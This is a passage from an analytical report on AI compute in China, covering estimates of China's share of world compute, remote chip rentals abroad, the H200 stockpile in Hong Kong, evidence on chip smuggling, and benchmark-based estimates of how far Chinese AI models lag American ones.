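SpaceXAI had about 640,000 H100e at the end of 2025. Subtracting the roughly 280,000 at Colossus 1 leaves 360,000 at Colossus 2, and 7% of that, about 25,000, is a rough estimate for Horinger. Colossus 2 has probably grown since then, so Horinger may well hold more. Even 50,000 H100e would be only 2.5% of China's compute, if China had 10% of the roughly 20 million H100e that chipmakers had sold worldwide by the end of 2025.

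Estimating China's total compute this way would take dozens of such studies, and smaller data centres are harder to recognise from above. The 7% figure is also a poor measure of the gap between the two countries. If Chinese companies spread their chips over more sites than American companies do, the gap between the countries is smaller than the gap between these two data centres.

### Why China's share is 5%, 10% or 15%

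The published figures for China measure different things:

| China's share | What it counts | Period | Smuggled chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just over 5% | Chips owned by Chinese companies, from sales estimates | Total at the end of 2025 | Probably left out |
| About 10% | Chips that ended up in China, from customs records and domestic production | Additions from 2022 to 2026 | Included if importers declared them or analysts added them |
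| About 15% | 16-bit performance of known clusters in China | In operation in March 2025 | Included if the cluster became public |

Most of the differences between these figures come from the methods used, so the figures are not good evidence that China's share fell from 15% to 5% within a year and then recovered.

The 5% figure for China's share comes from ownership data that Epoch AI published in April 2026, and equals one million of the 20 million H100e total. These data would normally count a smuggled chip as someone else's, because its official buyer is outside China. Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggling through 2025 is 660,000 H100e, and counting those chips as China's would raise its share to about 8%. The low and high ends of the smuggling estimate would give about 6.5% and 13%.

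Smuggling could therefore explain most of the difference between the ownership figure and the customs figure. This only weakly supports either figure, because Epoch AI produced all three estimates and one researcher, Isabel Juniewicz, worked on both the smuggling estimate and the Chip Imports explorer.

The choice of unit explains much of the remaining difference. The cluster database's 15% becomes 11% or less in H100e, the unit Epoch AI uses for its chip data. The cluster figure is also the oldest, dating from March 2025. The world's rated compute has recently grown about 2.6-fold in a year, so the clusters running then probably made up less than a third of the compute that existed by mid-2026. Even an accurate share from that date is weak evidence of the present one.

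About 10% is a reasonable central estimate for the share of AI compute located in China. It is consistent with the results of all three methods after these adjustments, but so are 7% and 13%.

### Chips that Chinese companies rent abroad

None of these shares measures use. The best-documented supplier of remote access is Megaspeed, a nominally Singaporean company that bought Nvidia servers, installed them in Southeast Asian data centres and rented them to Alibaba and other Chinese companies. It reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth at least $4.6 billion, between 2023 and November 2025 (Grunewald, 2026, *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*).

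Megaspeed is hard to classify even by ownership. Alibaba reportedly lent it money and took its Malaysian business as collateral. Reporters who visited its Singapore office in 2025 found two employees and learned that most of its directors were based in China. US officials suspect that some of its chips went on to China, which the company denies. A dataset that sorts chips by their owner's country of registration would assign all 136,000 to Singapore.

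Moonshot, the Chinese company that makes the Kimi models, reportedly approached European data centres about Nvidia chips. It mainly wanted capacity to run finished models but also asked about training clusters, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI lab Moonshot reportedly looked at European data centers*.

Until November 2026, Chinese companies could generally rent chips abroad legally as long as neither the owner of the chips nor its ultimate parent company had its headquarters in China. Export controls had focused on where chips go, and renting a chip does not move it. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) was still mapping how Chinese companies rented Nvidia chips abroad in August 2026.

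That autumn, Nvidia's cloud partners faced a quota under which 51% had to be non-Chinese (Downing, *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*, 2026). The House of Representatives had passed a bill against remote access, and Chinese companies hurried to secure capacity before the rules changed (International Business Times, *Chinese AI Firms Rush to Secure Nvidia Computing Power Overseas*, 2026).

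The Bureau of Industry and Security then issued a rule, effective 19 November, without waiting for Congress to finish. The rule is meant to bring remote access into line with the existing limits on physical shipments, according to the bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). It requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" compute to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China or certain other countries, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

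The rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, with an exception for companies headquartered in the United States. In the earlier example, the American owner of the Malaysian data centre could probably still import its chips without a licence, though the exporter would have to report the shipment. The owner would need a licence to rent the whole site to a Chinese developer.

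It is unclear how much compute Chinese companies use through remote access. Grunewald estimates that smuggled and remotely accessed chips together "probably make up almost half of China's AI compute". If China had two million H100e within its borders at the end of 2025, including 660,000 that were smuggled, remote access would have to add roughly 440,000 to 630,000 H100e to bring the combined share to 45–49%. China would then be using 12–13% of the world's compute. This calculation combines figures from different dates, so it indicates only the rough scale.

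The customs data provide a loose upper limit on how much computing power Chinese companies rent in third countries. If 72% of the world's compute is in the United States and 10% is in China, they could rent at most the remaining 18%. The actual figure must be well below that, because European, Japanese, Gulf and other customers also use the chips in third countries.

No public data series tracks these rentals because the usual sources miss them. Customs offices record nothing because no goods cross a border when a customer logs in. Before November 2026, most of these rentals needed no licence, so the government had no licence files to count. Cloud contracts are private, and a Chinese company can sign one through a subsidiary in another country. EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing Abroad* (2026) noted that BIS did not quantify the computing involved when it announced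 the licensing rule. Licence applications will now create some records, but they will cover only "significant" use, and BIS does not normally publish them.

### The chips waiting in Hong Kong

Some chips sold for use in China are sitting idle. About 600,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips were in storage in Hong Kong in November 2026, awaiting shipment to the mainland, according to two people familiar with the matter cited in the Reuters report *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (AsiaOne, 2026). The H200 has more memory than the H100 but the same rated speed, so the stock amounts to about 600,000 H100e, half of Anthropic's estimated compute at the end of 2025.

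The US government began allowing exports of the H200 to approved Chinese customers in December 2025 and had cleared ten companies by May 2026. The Chinese government held up the sales because it did not want Chinese companies to depend more on American technology. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported in August that each company's allowance was understood to be up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland.

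Hong Kong cannot supply enough power to run the chips there, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China*. If an H200 needs as much electricity as an H100, including its share of the server and network, 600,000 H200s would draw about 870 megawatts excluding cooling, nearly half the power of OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025.

The number of chips falls sharply at each stage between an export licence and a working chip. Licence records released in November show approvals for more than 879,000 chips, including some from AMD. About 600,000 H200s had reached Hong Kong, but Grunewald estimates that only about 40,000 had entered the mainland. The Reuters report is consistent with this estimate, because one of its sources said that several large internet companies had each received about 10,000. Prices also suggest that chips are scarce on the mainland. At the end of October,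 sellers there were asking more than six million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier.

Methods for estimating national compute would treat the stock of chips in Hong Kong differently. A sales database includes these chips, but a list of operating clusters does not. A customs series counts them as Chinese only if it combines Hong Kong with the mainland. American export law combines the two, but Hong Kong keeps its own trade statistics. Including the stock would raise China's share from 10% to 13%, measured against the world total at the end of 2025.

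Beijing could change the number of working chips within months by approving the imports. This would require no new sale or American licence, so sales data would show nothing unusual.

### The missing counts

Public data on compute by location lacks the number of chips installed at each site, along with their model, owner and the date they began operating. Data centre operators and their tenants have this information. A list of it would also settle most questions about ownership, though it would include the H200s in Hong Kong only once they were in operation.

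To measure each country's share of compute by use, analysts would need to know how much compute customers from that country rent, for example in chip-hours. Cloud companies already meter usage for billing, but they would need a common definition of a customer's home country. A Chinese developer that rents through a subsidiary in Singapore is Singaporean if the definition uses the address on the contract, but Chinese if it uses the ultimate parent, as the new American rule does. Even with a common definition, a cloud company that rents to a reseller may not know who the reseller's customers are.

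## How many restricted AI chips have been smuggled into China?

Smugglers had moved about 660,000 H100e of restricted AI chips into China by the end of 2025 (90% interval: 290,000 to 1.6 million), according to the most detailed public estimate, Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). The central figure equals about 3% of the world's AI compute at the time and roughly a third of China's. At the top of the interval, most of the compute in China would be smuggled. The estimate covers only chips that physically entered the country, not those that Chinese companies rent abroad.

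To reach a user, a smuggled chip must be diverted from a legal sale outside China and then resold inside China. Epoch AI estimates the total once from evidence of diversion and once from evidence of resale, then combines the two estimates.

### The list of alleged cases

Epoch AI used indictments and news reports to compile a list of twelve alleged diversion cases from 2024 and 2025, leaving out attempts known to have failed. The cases add up to about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e. The smallest involves a college student with six chips. The two largest, named after the companies Supermicro and Megaspeed, account for 252,000 H100e, or about nine tenths of the total.

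The true amount could be lower than 282,000, because courts have confirmed few of the allegations and some of the chips may never have reached China. It could also be much higher, because the list contains only cases that became public. Epoch AI adjusts for both problems. In simplified form, the calculation is

smuggled compute = alleged compute × share that reached China × accuracy of reports ÷ detection rate

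Epoch AI assumes that between half and all of the Supermicro servers reached China, and between none and all of Megaspeed's missing chips. It estimates the accuracy of reports at about 80% and the detection rate, the share of all diversion that investigators or journalists know about, at about 25%.

At the middle of each range, about 190,000 of the 282,000 H100e reached China. The discount for inaccurate reports lowers this to about 150,000, and dividing by 25% gives roughly 610,000. Epoch AI's full simulation gives a median of 530,000, with a 90% interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

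### Supermicro and Megaspeed

The largest entry comes from a criminal case against people connected with Super Micro Computer, an American server maker. In March 2026, federal prosecutors in New York charged co-founder Yih-Shyan Liaw, an employee and an outside broker, Ting-Wei Sun, with conspiring to divert about $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. Sun has pleaded guilty to four counts, including conspiracy to violate export controls (AsiaOne, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*, 2026). Liaw denies the charges (Constantin, *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*, 2026).

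Sun's plea is strong evidence that a scheme existed, but it does not establish how large it was. In the March indictment, prosecutors gave a figure, $510 million, only for servers that reached China in April and May 2025. They also alleged that most of the servers went to China, which is why Epoch AI's range starts at half of the $2.5 billion. The buyer was reportedly a company in Bangkok. Grunewald points out that the servers would have needed more than 100 megawatts of data centre capacity, and Thailand has only a few hundred.

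The Megaspeed entry is based on an incomplete inventory. In late 2025, at the US government's request, Nvidia audited Megaspeed's stock and found about 86,000 of the 136,000 chips Megaspeed had imported. Epoch AI counted the missing 50,000, most of them from the Blackwell generation, as 111,000 H100 equivalents. Nvidia later said it had visited more warehouses and identified "substantially" all of the chips, but it has not said how many it found there. Two of the eight data centre operators that Nvidia said it had visited told reporters they did not have Megaspeed's servers.

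Megaspeed denies smuggling. The US Justice Department is leading a criminal investigation into the company, and Nvidia ended sales to it in June 2025, according to Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026). Bloomberg found that Megaspeed imported another $787 million worth of Nvidia chips after Nvidia stopped selling to it (Stanciuc, *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban*, 2026). In late November 2026, the US government blacklisted Megaspeed and several related companies.

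The estimate depends heavily on whether Nvidia really found the missing chips. If it did, the alleged cases total 171,000 H100e instead of 282,000, and the rough calculation above gives about 430,000 instead of 610,000.

The two entries may also overlap. In April 2026, Epoch AI believed that the Supermicro defendants' customer and Megaspeed were different companies with different suppliers. But in a new indictment unsealed on 8 December, prosecutors alleged that the defendants had diverted servers partly on behalf of Megaspeed and its customers, according to the US Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026). The new indictment adds a Chinese electronics executive to the case and drops Sun, who had already pleaded guilty. Megaspeed is not a defendant.

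Liaw allegedly told a broker to buy more than 1,000 servers and ship them to Megaspeed (Farrell 2026, *DOJ links Megaspeed to multibillion-dollar Nvidia-chip smuggling scheme*). At eight chips per server, that would be more than 8,000 chips, about a tenth of the Supermicro entry. Some of these chips could also be counted among Megaspeed's missing 50,000, but double counting on this scale would matter less than the uncertainty about Nvidia's audit.

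### The detection rate

The detection rate matters more than any other number in the calculation. Suppose investigators and journalists know of 100,000 smuggled chips. The total is 125,000 if they detect 80% of all smuggling, 400,000 if they detect 25%, and a million if they detect 10%. Epoch AI's 90% range for the detection rate is 10–80% in its main text but 10–60% in a note. With a maximum of 60%, the lowest total in this example would be about 167,000.

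Epoch AI based its central value of 25% partly on detection rates for tax evasion (25%) and corporate fraud (33%). It considers chip smuggling more similar to these crimes than to drug smuggling, because detecting a smuggler is easier than intercepting a shipment. Once investigators identify a company that has repeatedly diverted chips, they can also learn about its earlier shipments.

However, unlike export control officers, tax authorities can demand a taxpayer's records and audit a random sample of returns to learn how much evasion their ordinary work misses. Smuggled chips end up in China, where selling them is legal. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025) reported that BIS had just six export control officers for East, South and Southeast Asia. Chinese law and an agreement between the US and Chinese governments reportedly limit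 BIS's investigations inside China.

Grunewald and Fist also point out that researchers uncovered large-scale chip smuggling to Russia because Ukrainian soldiers had collected Russian military hardware, while nobody in China has a similar incentive to expose smuggled chips. American chip companies are better placed to trace their products, but exporters face criminal penalties only for wilful violations, so they have little reason to investigate more than the law requires. These obstacles suggest that chip smuggling is less likely to be detected than tax evasion.

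The size of the largest schemes suggests a higher detection rate for them. Thousands of servers need financing, warehouses and customers, each of which can attract attention. If investigators find large schemes more often than small ones, a single rate for both is misleading. Suppose investigators know of 80% of the compute in schemes as large as the Supermicro and Megaspeed cases, but 25% of the rest. Before any discount for false allegations, the 282,000 H100e on the list would then imply a total of about 435,000, compared with 1.13 million at a uniform rate of 25%.

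The detection rate for a given period also rises over time, because many cases become public late. BIS had stopped Supermicro's shipments to the suspected buyer long before prosecutors announced charges. In November 2026, *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* (Tom's Hardware) reported charges against a Chinese national over 917 allegedly smuggled servers, a case not on Epoch AI's list.

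A much larger allegation appeared at about the same time. According to Grunewald, two people told *The Information* that a former Megaspeed executive had helped arrange shipments of about 240,000 banned chips into China. Prosecutors have not charged her. The figure exceeds the 157,000 chips on Epoch AI's entire list, though it is unclear how many chips are counted in both. If half of the 240,000 were not already on the list and arrived by the end of 2025, the known allegations would total 277,000 chips, about 60% of the 466,000 that Epoch AI estimates for all smuggling, known and unknown. In that case, either the true total is higher than Epoch AI's estimate, or investigators and journalists now know about much more than a quarter of the smuggled chips.

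### The resale market

Epoch AI estimates resales by multiplying the number of dealers who sell restricted chips in China by the number of chips each one sells. Reporters can find these dealers because the trade is legal there and dealers need customers. In the summer of 2024 the *Wall Street Journal* reported more than 70 distributors, and the *New York Times* found nearly 100 shops that claimed to sell the chips.

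Sales per dealer are far less certain. One dealer told the *New York Times* that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time, and another described a single order of 2,000. For 2024, Epoch AI assumes 38 to 150 dealers, each selling 204 to 12,000 chips a year. Because both ranges are wide, their geometric means are the natural midpoints. These are about 75 dealers and 1,600 chips per dealer, which gives 120,000 chips a year. Multiplying the two low ends gives about 8,000 chips, and multiplying the two high ends gives 1.8 million.

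The number of dealers is even less certain for 2025, because fewer news reports counted them. Epoch AI also allows for larger sales between April and July, when the United States had restricted sales of the H20, Nvidia's chip for the Chinese market. The *Financial Times* reported that more than $1 billion worth of smuggled chips were sold in those months, almost $400 million worth by one dealer.

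Some companies probably import chips without a dealer, so Epoch AI assumes that dealers handle about 82% of smuggled chips (range 57–96%) and scales up its estimate accordingly. This percentage is also a guess about how much smuggling outsiders cannot see. The median estimate from the resale side is 700,000 H100e, with an interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

Epoch AI combines the two sides by averaging random draws from each, giving more weight to diversion because indictments contain specific quantities. The result, 660,000, is higher than the midpoint of the two medians, 615,000, even though diversion has the lower median and more weight. Both distributions have a long upper tail, so a few very large draws push up the averages.

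Averaging the two sides also narrows the interval, which is justified only to the extent that their errors are independent. Five of the twelve alleged cases also appear in Epoch AI's table of resale evidence, so the two sides are not fully independent.

### The CNAS and ChinaTalk estimates

Grunewald and Fist's estimate, published by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, has a median of about 140,000 chips smuggled into China in 2024. They drew on reports from six news outlets and on 132 online listings for restricted chips in China. The listings that stated the seller's stock implied a total of around 100,000 H100s in December 2024, but Grunewald and Fist called these data patchy and probably unreliable.

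In October 2023, the same authors had estimated a 50% chance that more than 12,500 chips would be smuggled in 2024 if there was a concerted effort. Their later median estimate was eleven times that number. Much of the new evidence came from journalists, so the later estimate could easily have been lower if there had been less reporting.

Aqib Zakaria, an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk, then used the CNAS figure as the starting point for an estimate of smuggling in 2025. Epoch AI compares the results with its own:

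| Smuggled compute (90% interval) | Earlier estimate | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 103,000 H100e (13,000–599,000), CNAS | 159,000 H100e (64,000–419,000) |
| 2025 | 312,000 H100e (176,000–565,000), ChinaTalk | 480,000 H100e (189,000–1.29 million) |
| Both years | 452,000 H100e (194,000–1.3 million), ChinaTalk | 663,000 H100e (294,000–1.59 million) |

Part of the difference comes from the types of chips. For 2025, Epoch AI's estimate is 30% above Zakaria's in number of chips but 54% above it in H100e. Epoch AI assumes that about half of the chips smuggled that year were Blackwells, which are much faster than the H100s that make up more of Zakaria's total.

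Each median lies within the other estimate's interval, but this is weak confirmation. The CNAS model strongly influenced Epoch AI's resale model, which uses the same ranges for the number of dealers in 2024 and for their usual sales. Zakaria's estimate incorporates the CNAS result directly. All three rely on many of the same news reports, and Grunewald, Fist and Zakaria gave Epoch AI feedback. If dealers exaggerated their sales to reporters, all three estimates would probably be too high. The intervals are also so wide that estimates could differ by a factor of three and still appear to agree.

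### The gap between Chinese and Malaysian customs records

Customs records provide evidence that does not depend on what prosecutors or journalists discover. Juniewicz compared Chinese and Malaysian records of the same trade, known as mirror statistics. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

At the prices per H100e in the Supermicro and Megaspeed cases, the missing $3.2 billion would buy about 180,000 to 210,000 H100e. That quantity, from a single route, would equal roughly 30% of Epoch AI's central estimate of 660,000. The estimate may already include the same servers, so adding the two figures could count them twice.

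Smuggling would explain the direction of the gap. Someone exporting restricted servers illegally has more reason to hide them from Malaysian customs than from Chinese customs. Malaysia introduced permit requirements for American AI chips in 2025. In June 2026, its customs officers seized 72 servers worth $12.9 million that were awaiting re-export from Kuala Lumpur's airport, according to The Standard's *Malaysia customs seizes AI chips worth 13 mln at Kuala Lumpur airport*. In October, the Associated Press' *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026) reported on another shipment, which had a false customs declaration. The two shipments together were worth less than 1% of the gap, and both came after the period the gap covers.

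Import and export records can also differ without anyone making a false declaration. Countries usually record imports by where the goods were made, but exports by the destination known when they leave. If a factory in Malaysia sells a server to a trader in Hong Kong, who sells it on to Shanghai, China may record an import from Malaysia while Malaysia records an export to Hong Kong.

Customs offices may also classify the same machine under different product codes, or omit goods that pass through a free-trade zone from their statistics. Import values usually include freight and insurance, but these add far too little to explain a sixfold difference. Some of the servers may have contained no AI chips, or only H20s, which Nvidia could legally sell to China until April 2025.

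More customs data could help distinguish these explanations. If Malaysia recorded unusually large server exports to Hong Kong or Singapore in the same years, indirect trade would be a likely cause. If the gap appeared only after the United States tightened its controls, and only for servers expensive enough to contain AI chips, smuggling would be more likely. For now, the gap is consistent with large-scale smuggling but does not show how much took place.

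### Small purchases in public records

C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, searched Chinese government records and Southeast Asian trade data for restricted Nvidia chips. It found that Chinese universities and research institutions had bought at least 56 of them, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026. It also identified 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million in total, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025.

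The universities paid an average of about $30,000 per chip. At that price, the 50 shipments would contain around 450 chips, so the study documents roughly 500 chips in all. This is about a thousandth of Epoch AI's estimate. C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the true volume, because it counted only chips that the available documents explicitly mention.

The study is more useful as evidence of who receives the chips. The procurement records identify buyers, many with ties to the Chinese government and defence industry, while most of the allegations on Epoch AI's list concern people who sold or shipped the chips. The records also show that some smuggling consists of very small purchases, which prosecutors are unlikely to pursue individually.

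### Nvidia's changing position

In May 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was no evidence that AI chips were being diverted to China. In November 2026, despite the gap in the Megaspeed audit, he said Nvidia had "counted every one" of Megaspeed's chips.

Huang's position had changed by 3 December 2026, when he told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it", according to Mollman's *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (2026). It was the first time he had acknowledged that Nvidia's advanced chips were smuggled to China, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026).

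Huang (2026) was more guarded in his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang*. He wrote that he had not believed Megaspeed was diverting chips and that Nvidia would continue to investigate. He also said he believed Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer it thought was diverting them.

Nvidia and its critics now agree that smuggling happens, but Nvidia's Jensen Huang gave no figure for its scale. According to *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (McGuire, 2026), senators repeatedly asked Huang how many chips had gone to Megaspeed, and he answered evasively. McGuire argues that investigators need to work with Nvidia and all its customers to determine how many chips went to each data centre. That count would show how many chips are missing, but not whether they are in China.

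### How two incomplete lists could reveal the total

There is a way to estimate a hidden total without guessing the detection rate. Biologists use it to count animals, and it requires two incomplete lists of the same population. Suppose prosecutors have a list of 60,000 smuggled chips, journalists have a list of 40,000, and 10,000 chips are on both. Prosecutors therefore know about a quarter of the journalists' chips. If they also know about a quarter of all smuggled chips, the total is 60,000 divided by 0.25, or 240,000. In general,

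total = chips on list A × chips on list B ÷ chips on both lists

The two lists together contain 90,000 different chips, so another 150,000 would be on neither.

The calculation works only if being on one list does not make a chip more or less likely to be on the other. If journalists investigate companies that prosecutors have already named, the lists will overlap too much. With 20,000 shared chips instead of 10,000, the formula gives 120,000, half the true total in this example. Large schemes cause the same error because journalists and prosecutors both find them easily. If journalists avoid cases that are already in court, the overlap will be too small. With 5,000 shared chips, the formula gives 480,000.

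Epoch AI acknowledges that it cannot tell how much the smuggling alleged in the Supermicro indictment overlaps with the sales reported by the *Financial Times*. The indictment alleges that $510 million worth of servers reached China in the same period for which the newspaper found more than $1 billion of sales. Supermicro's servers featured prominently in the newspaper's reporting, but so did machines from Dell and Asus. The servers in the indictment could account for about half of those sales or none of them.

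Tracing serial numbers could help establish how many chips have been smuggled, and a case from November 2026 shows how. Bloomberg's *Nvidia's Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026) reported that two Chinese companies had installed Blackwell chips in a Shanghai data centre. Bloomberg identified the chips from serial numbers in Chinese documents. Gigabyte, a Taiwanese server maker, matched the numbers to a server it had shipped to a customer in Malaysia in late 2025, according to TechSpot's *Gigabyte says server with banned Nvidia chips found in Shanghai was shipped* (2026). Gigabyte said it did not know how the server, which contained 72 chips, had reached Shanghai.

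Matching the serial number of a server found in China to a manufacturer's records shows where one machine went, but estimating the total would require many such matches. Manufacturers have serial numbers for the servers they sold, but there is no public list of serial numbers found in China to compare them with. Most of the public evidence consists of dollar values, dealers' claims and estimated numbers of chips, which nobody can match to individual machines.

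The detection rate is unknown, but investigators could measure it by matching chip identities across borders, among other ways. If they obtained the serial numbers of 2,000 smuggled chips in China, chosen without regard to known cases, they could check how many had already appeared in an investigation or a news report. If 500 had, the detection rate would be about 25%, as Epoch AI assumes. If 200 had, the rate would be 10%, and the same list of known cases would imply two and a half times as much smuggling as it would at 25%.

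## Have export controls slowed AI development in China?

Export controls have probably made AI chips scarcer in China and held back domestic chip production. Their effect on Chinese AI models is much less clear. Most estimates from 2026 put the best Chinese models four to nine months behind the best American ones, which is similar to the gap in earlier years. Nobody knows how large the gap would have been without the controls.

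### How the rules changed

There has never been a single policy to evaluate, because the United States has repeatedly changed what Chinese companies can buy:

- In October 2022, it restricted exports to China of advanced AI chips and of the equipment for making advanced chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which exchanged data with other chips more slowly and so stayed within the limits.
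- In October 2023, it tightened the rules to cover the A800 and H800, along with more equipment. Nvidia then designed the H20, which had much less computing speed but plenty of memory.
- In December 2024, it restricted high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory that supplies an AI chip with data.
- In April 2025, it restricted the H20, but in July it agreed to allow sales again. The Chinese government then discouraged companies from buying the chip.
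- In December 2025, President Trump allowed Nvidia to sell the far more powerful H200. Chinese companies had to wait several months before they could order any, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia market share in China falls to less than 60 percent*.
- In November 2026, it began to require licences for much of the compute that Chinese companies rent abroad.

During 2026, H200 deliveries to China fell far behind US approvals. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, pressed his staff to approve sales faster, according to The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. Yet in July he told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of the chips had reached the mainland or Hong Kong (Quaggin 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). In August, Beijing allowed in the first chips, for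 ByteDance and Tencent.

By November, Nvidia had stopped shipping its licensed Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H200, after selling $2.4 billion worth in its latest quarter (Betz 2026, *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*). Even at $20,000 each, that would be only 120,000 chips, a fifth of the 600,000 H200s reportedly waiting in Hong Kong. Kessler's statement makes large earlier sales unlikely, so either Nvidia had not yet booked most of the Hong Kong stock as revenue, or one of the figures is wrong.

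### Four meanings of "working"

People who say the controls are working may mean that China has less compute, that Chinese models are weaker, that China's chip industry is developing more slowly, or that the United States has a longer lead. A policy can achieve one of these and hinder another. A ban on Nvidia's chips immediately reduces the compute that Chinese companies can buy, but it also sends their money to Huawei, which can spend it on developing better chips. Allowing H200 sales has the opposite effects.

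The American lead also depends on what happens in the United States. If American companies buy the chips that Nvidia cannot sell to China, the lead may grow even though Chinese developers are no worse off. If lost sales leave Nvidia with less money for research, the lead may shrink even though the controls have weakened Chinese models.

### Compute in China

About 10% of the world's AI compute is in China. The country's share of the known clusters in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* fell from about 40% in early 2022 to 15% in March 2025. Export controls could explain much of that drop, but American companies also began spending far more on AI after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, a month after the first controls. If China's compute had doubled while everyone else's grew eightfold, its share would have fallen from 40% to 14% even without export controls.

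Mainland prices for H200 servers tripled within a year, which is better evidence of scarcity. Chinese developers have also complained. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money, but he didn't say how many chips it lacked.

Chinese chips have not fully filled the gap left by export controls. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's chips but could not complete a training run, even with help from Huawei engineers, and went back to Nvidia. Beijing is also partly responsible for the scarcity in 2026, since it has kept most of Nvidia's H200 chips out of the country.

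### How far behind are Chinese models?

The most careful comparisons come from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that tests AI models. It treats models as students and benchmark tasks as exam questions. Each model has a capability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the model solves the task with probability

1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI finds the values of θ and δ that best fit all the results, giving equal weight to five subject areas. It then compares the trends in the best American and best Chinese models.

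In May 2026, CAISI (2026) estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the American frontier. It scored 800 on CAISI's scale, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. A 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a task, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 14 times as high. It would solve 93% of the tasks that DeepSeek V4 Pro had an even chance of solving.

DeepSeek's own tests suggested a lag of only two months. They differ from CAISI's estimate largely because of the choice of benchmarks. On GPQA-Diamond, a public set of science questions, DeepSeek V4 got 90% right and GPT-5.5 got 96%. On PortBench, a private test in which models rewrite programs in another language, DeepSeek V4 scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. CAISI's estimate is more credible because developers can train on public questions, deliberately or not, and because CAISI committed to its benchmarks before seeing the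 results.

In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in June 2026, was about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. In cybersecurity, it matched a model that was four months older. The next major Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, did better than GLM-5.2 in cybersecurity but remained well behind the leading models. In tests by CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), it never gained full control of a target program in 41 attempts to exploit known flaws, while the best models did so in about 20 (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026)).

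Other estimates cover different periods or groups of models. Epoch AI compares the countries on its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. It also found that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026 (Epoch AI). According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, AISI put the lag of open models at four to seven months, down from six to ten at the start of 2025. Many leading open models are Chinese, but these two figures compare open and closed models, not countries.

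| Estimate | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2023–2025 | Best Chinese and American models | 7 months on average (range 4–14) |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the American frontier | About 8 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and GPT-5.2 | About 6 months |
| Epoch AI, since January 2026 | Best open and closed models | 4 months on average |
| AISI, 2026 | Open models and the frontier | 4–7 months |

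In November, Ahmed put the lag at up to nine months (*Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, 2026). These differences are too small to establish a trend. Developers release new models only every few months, so a Chinese model's performance often falls between that of two American ones. A Chinese model released in June that is better than an American model from October but worse than one from December is either eight or six months behind, depending on which one it is compared with. scaling01 recommends comparing smooth trend lines instead (*Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*), as CAISI did for DeepSeek V4.

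Some analysts report the gap between American and Chinese AI models as a percentage. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index put the two countries' top models 2.7% apart, according to Caixin Global's *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance* (2026). Bloomberg Intelligence's measure fell from 9% in May to 6% in June, after averaging 10–15% over the previous year (*China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%*, 2026). In October, the state-owned newspaper China Daily gave a figure of about 3% in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026).

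A small gap in scores can mean a large difference in error rates when both models are close to the maximum score. DeepSeek V4 scored only six percentage points below GPT-5.5 on GPQA-Diamond, but it made two and a half times as many mistakes. The gap is therefore compatible with a lag of many months.

### Huawei's chips

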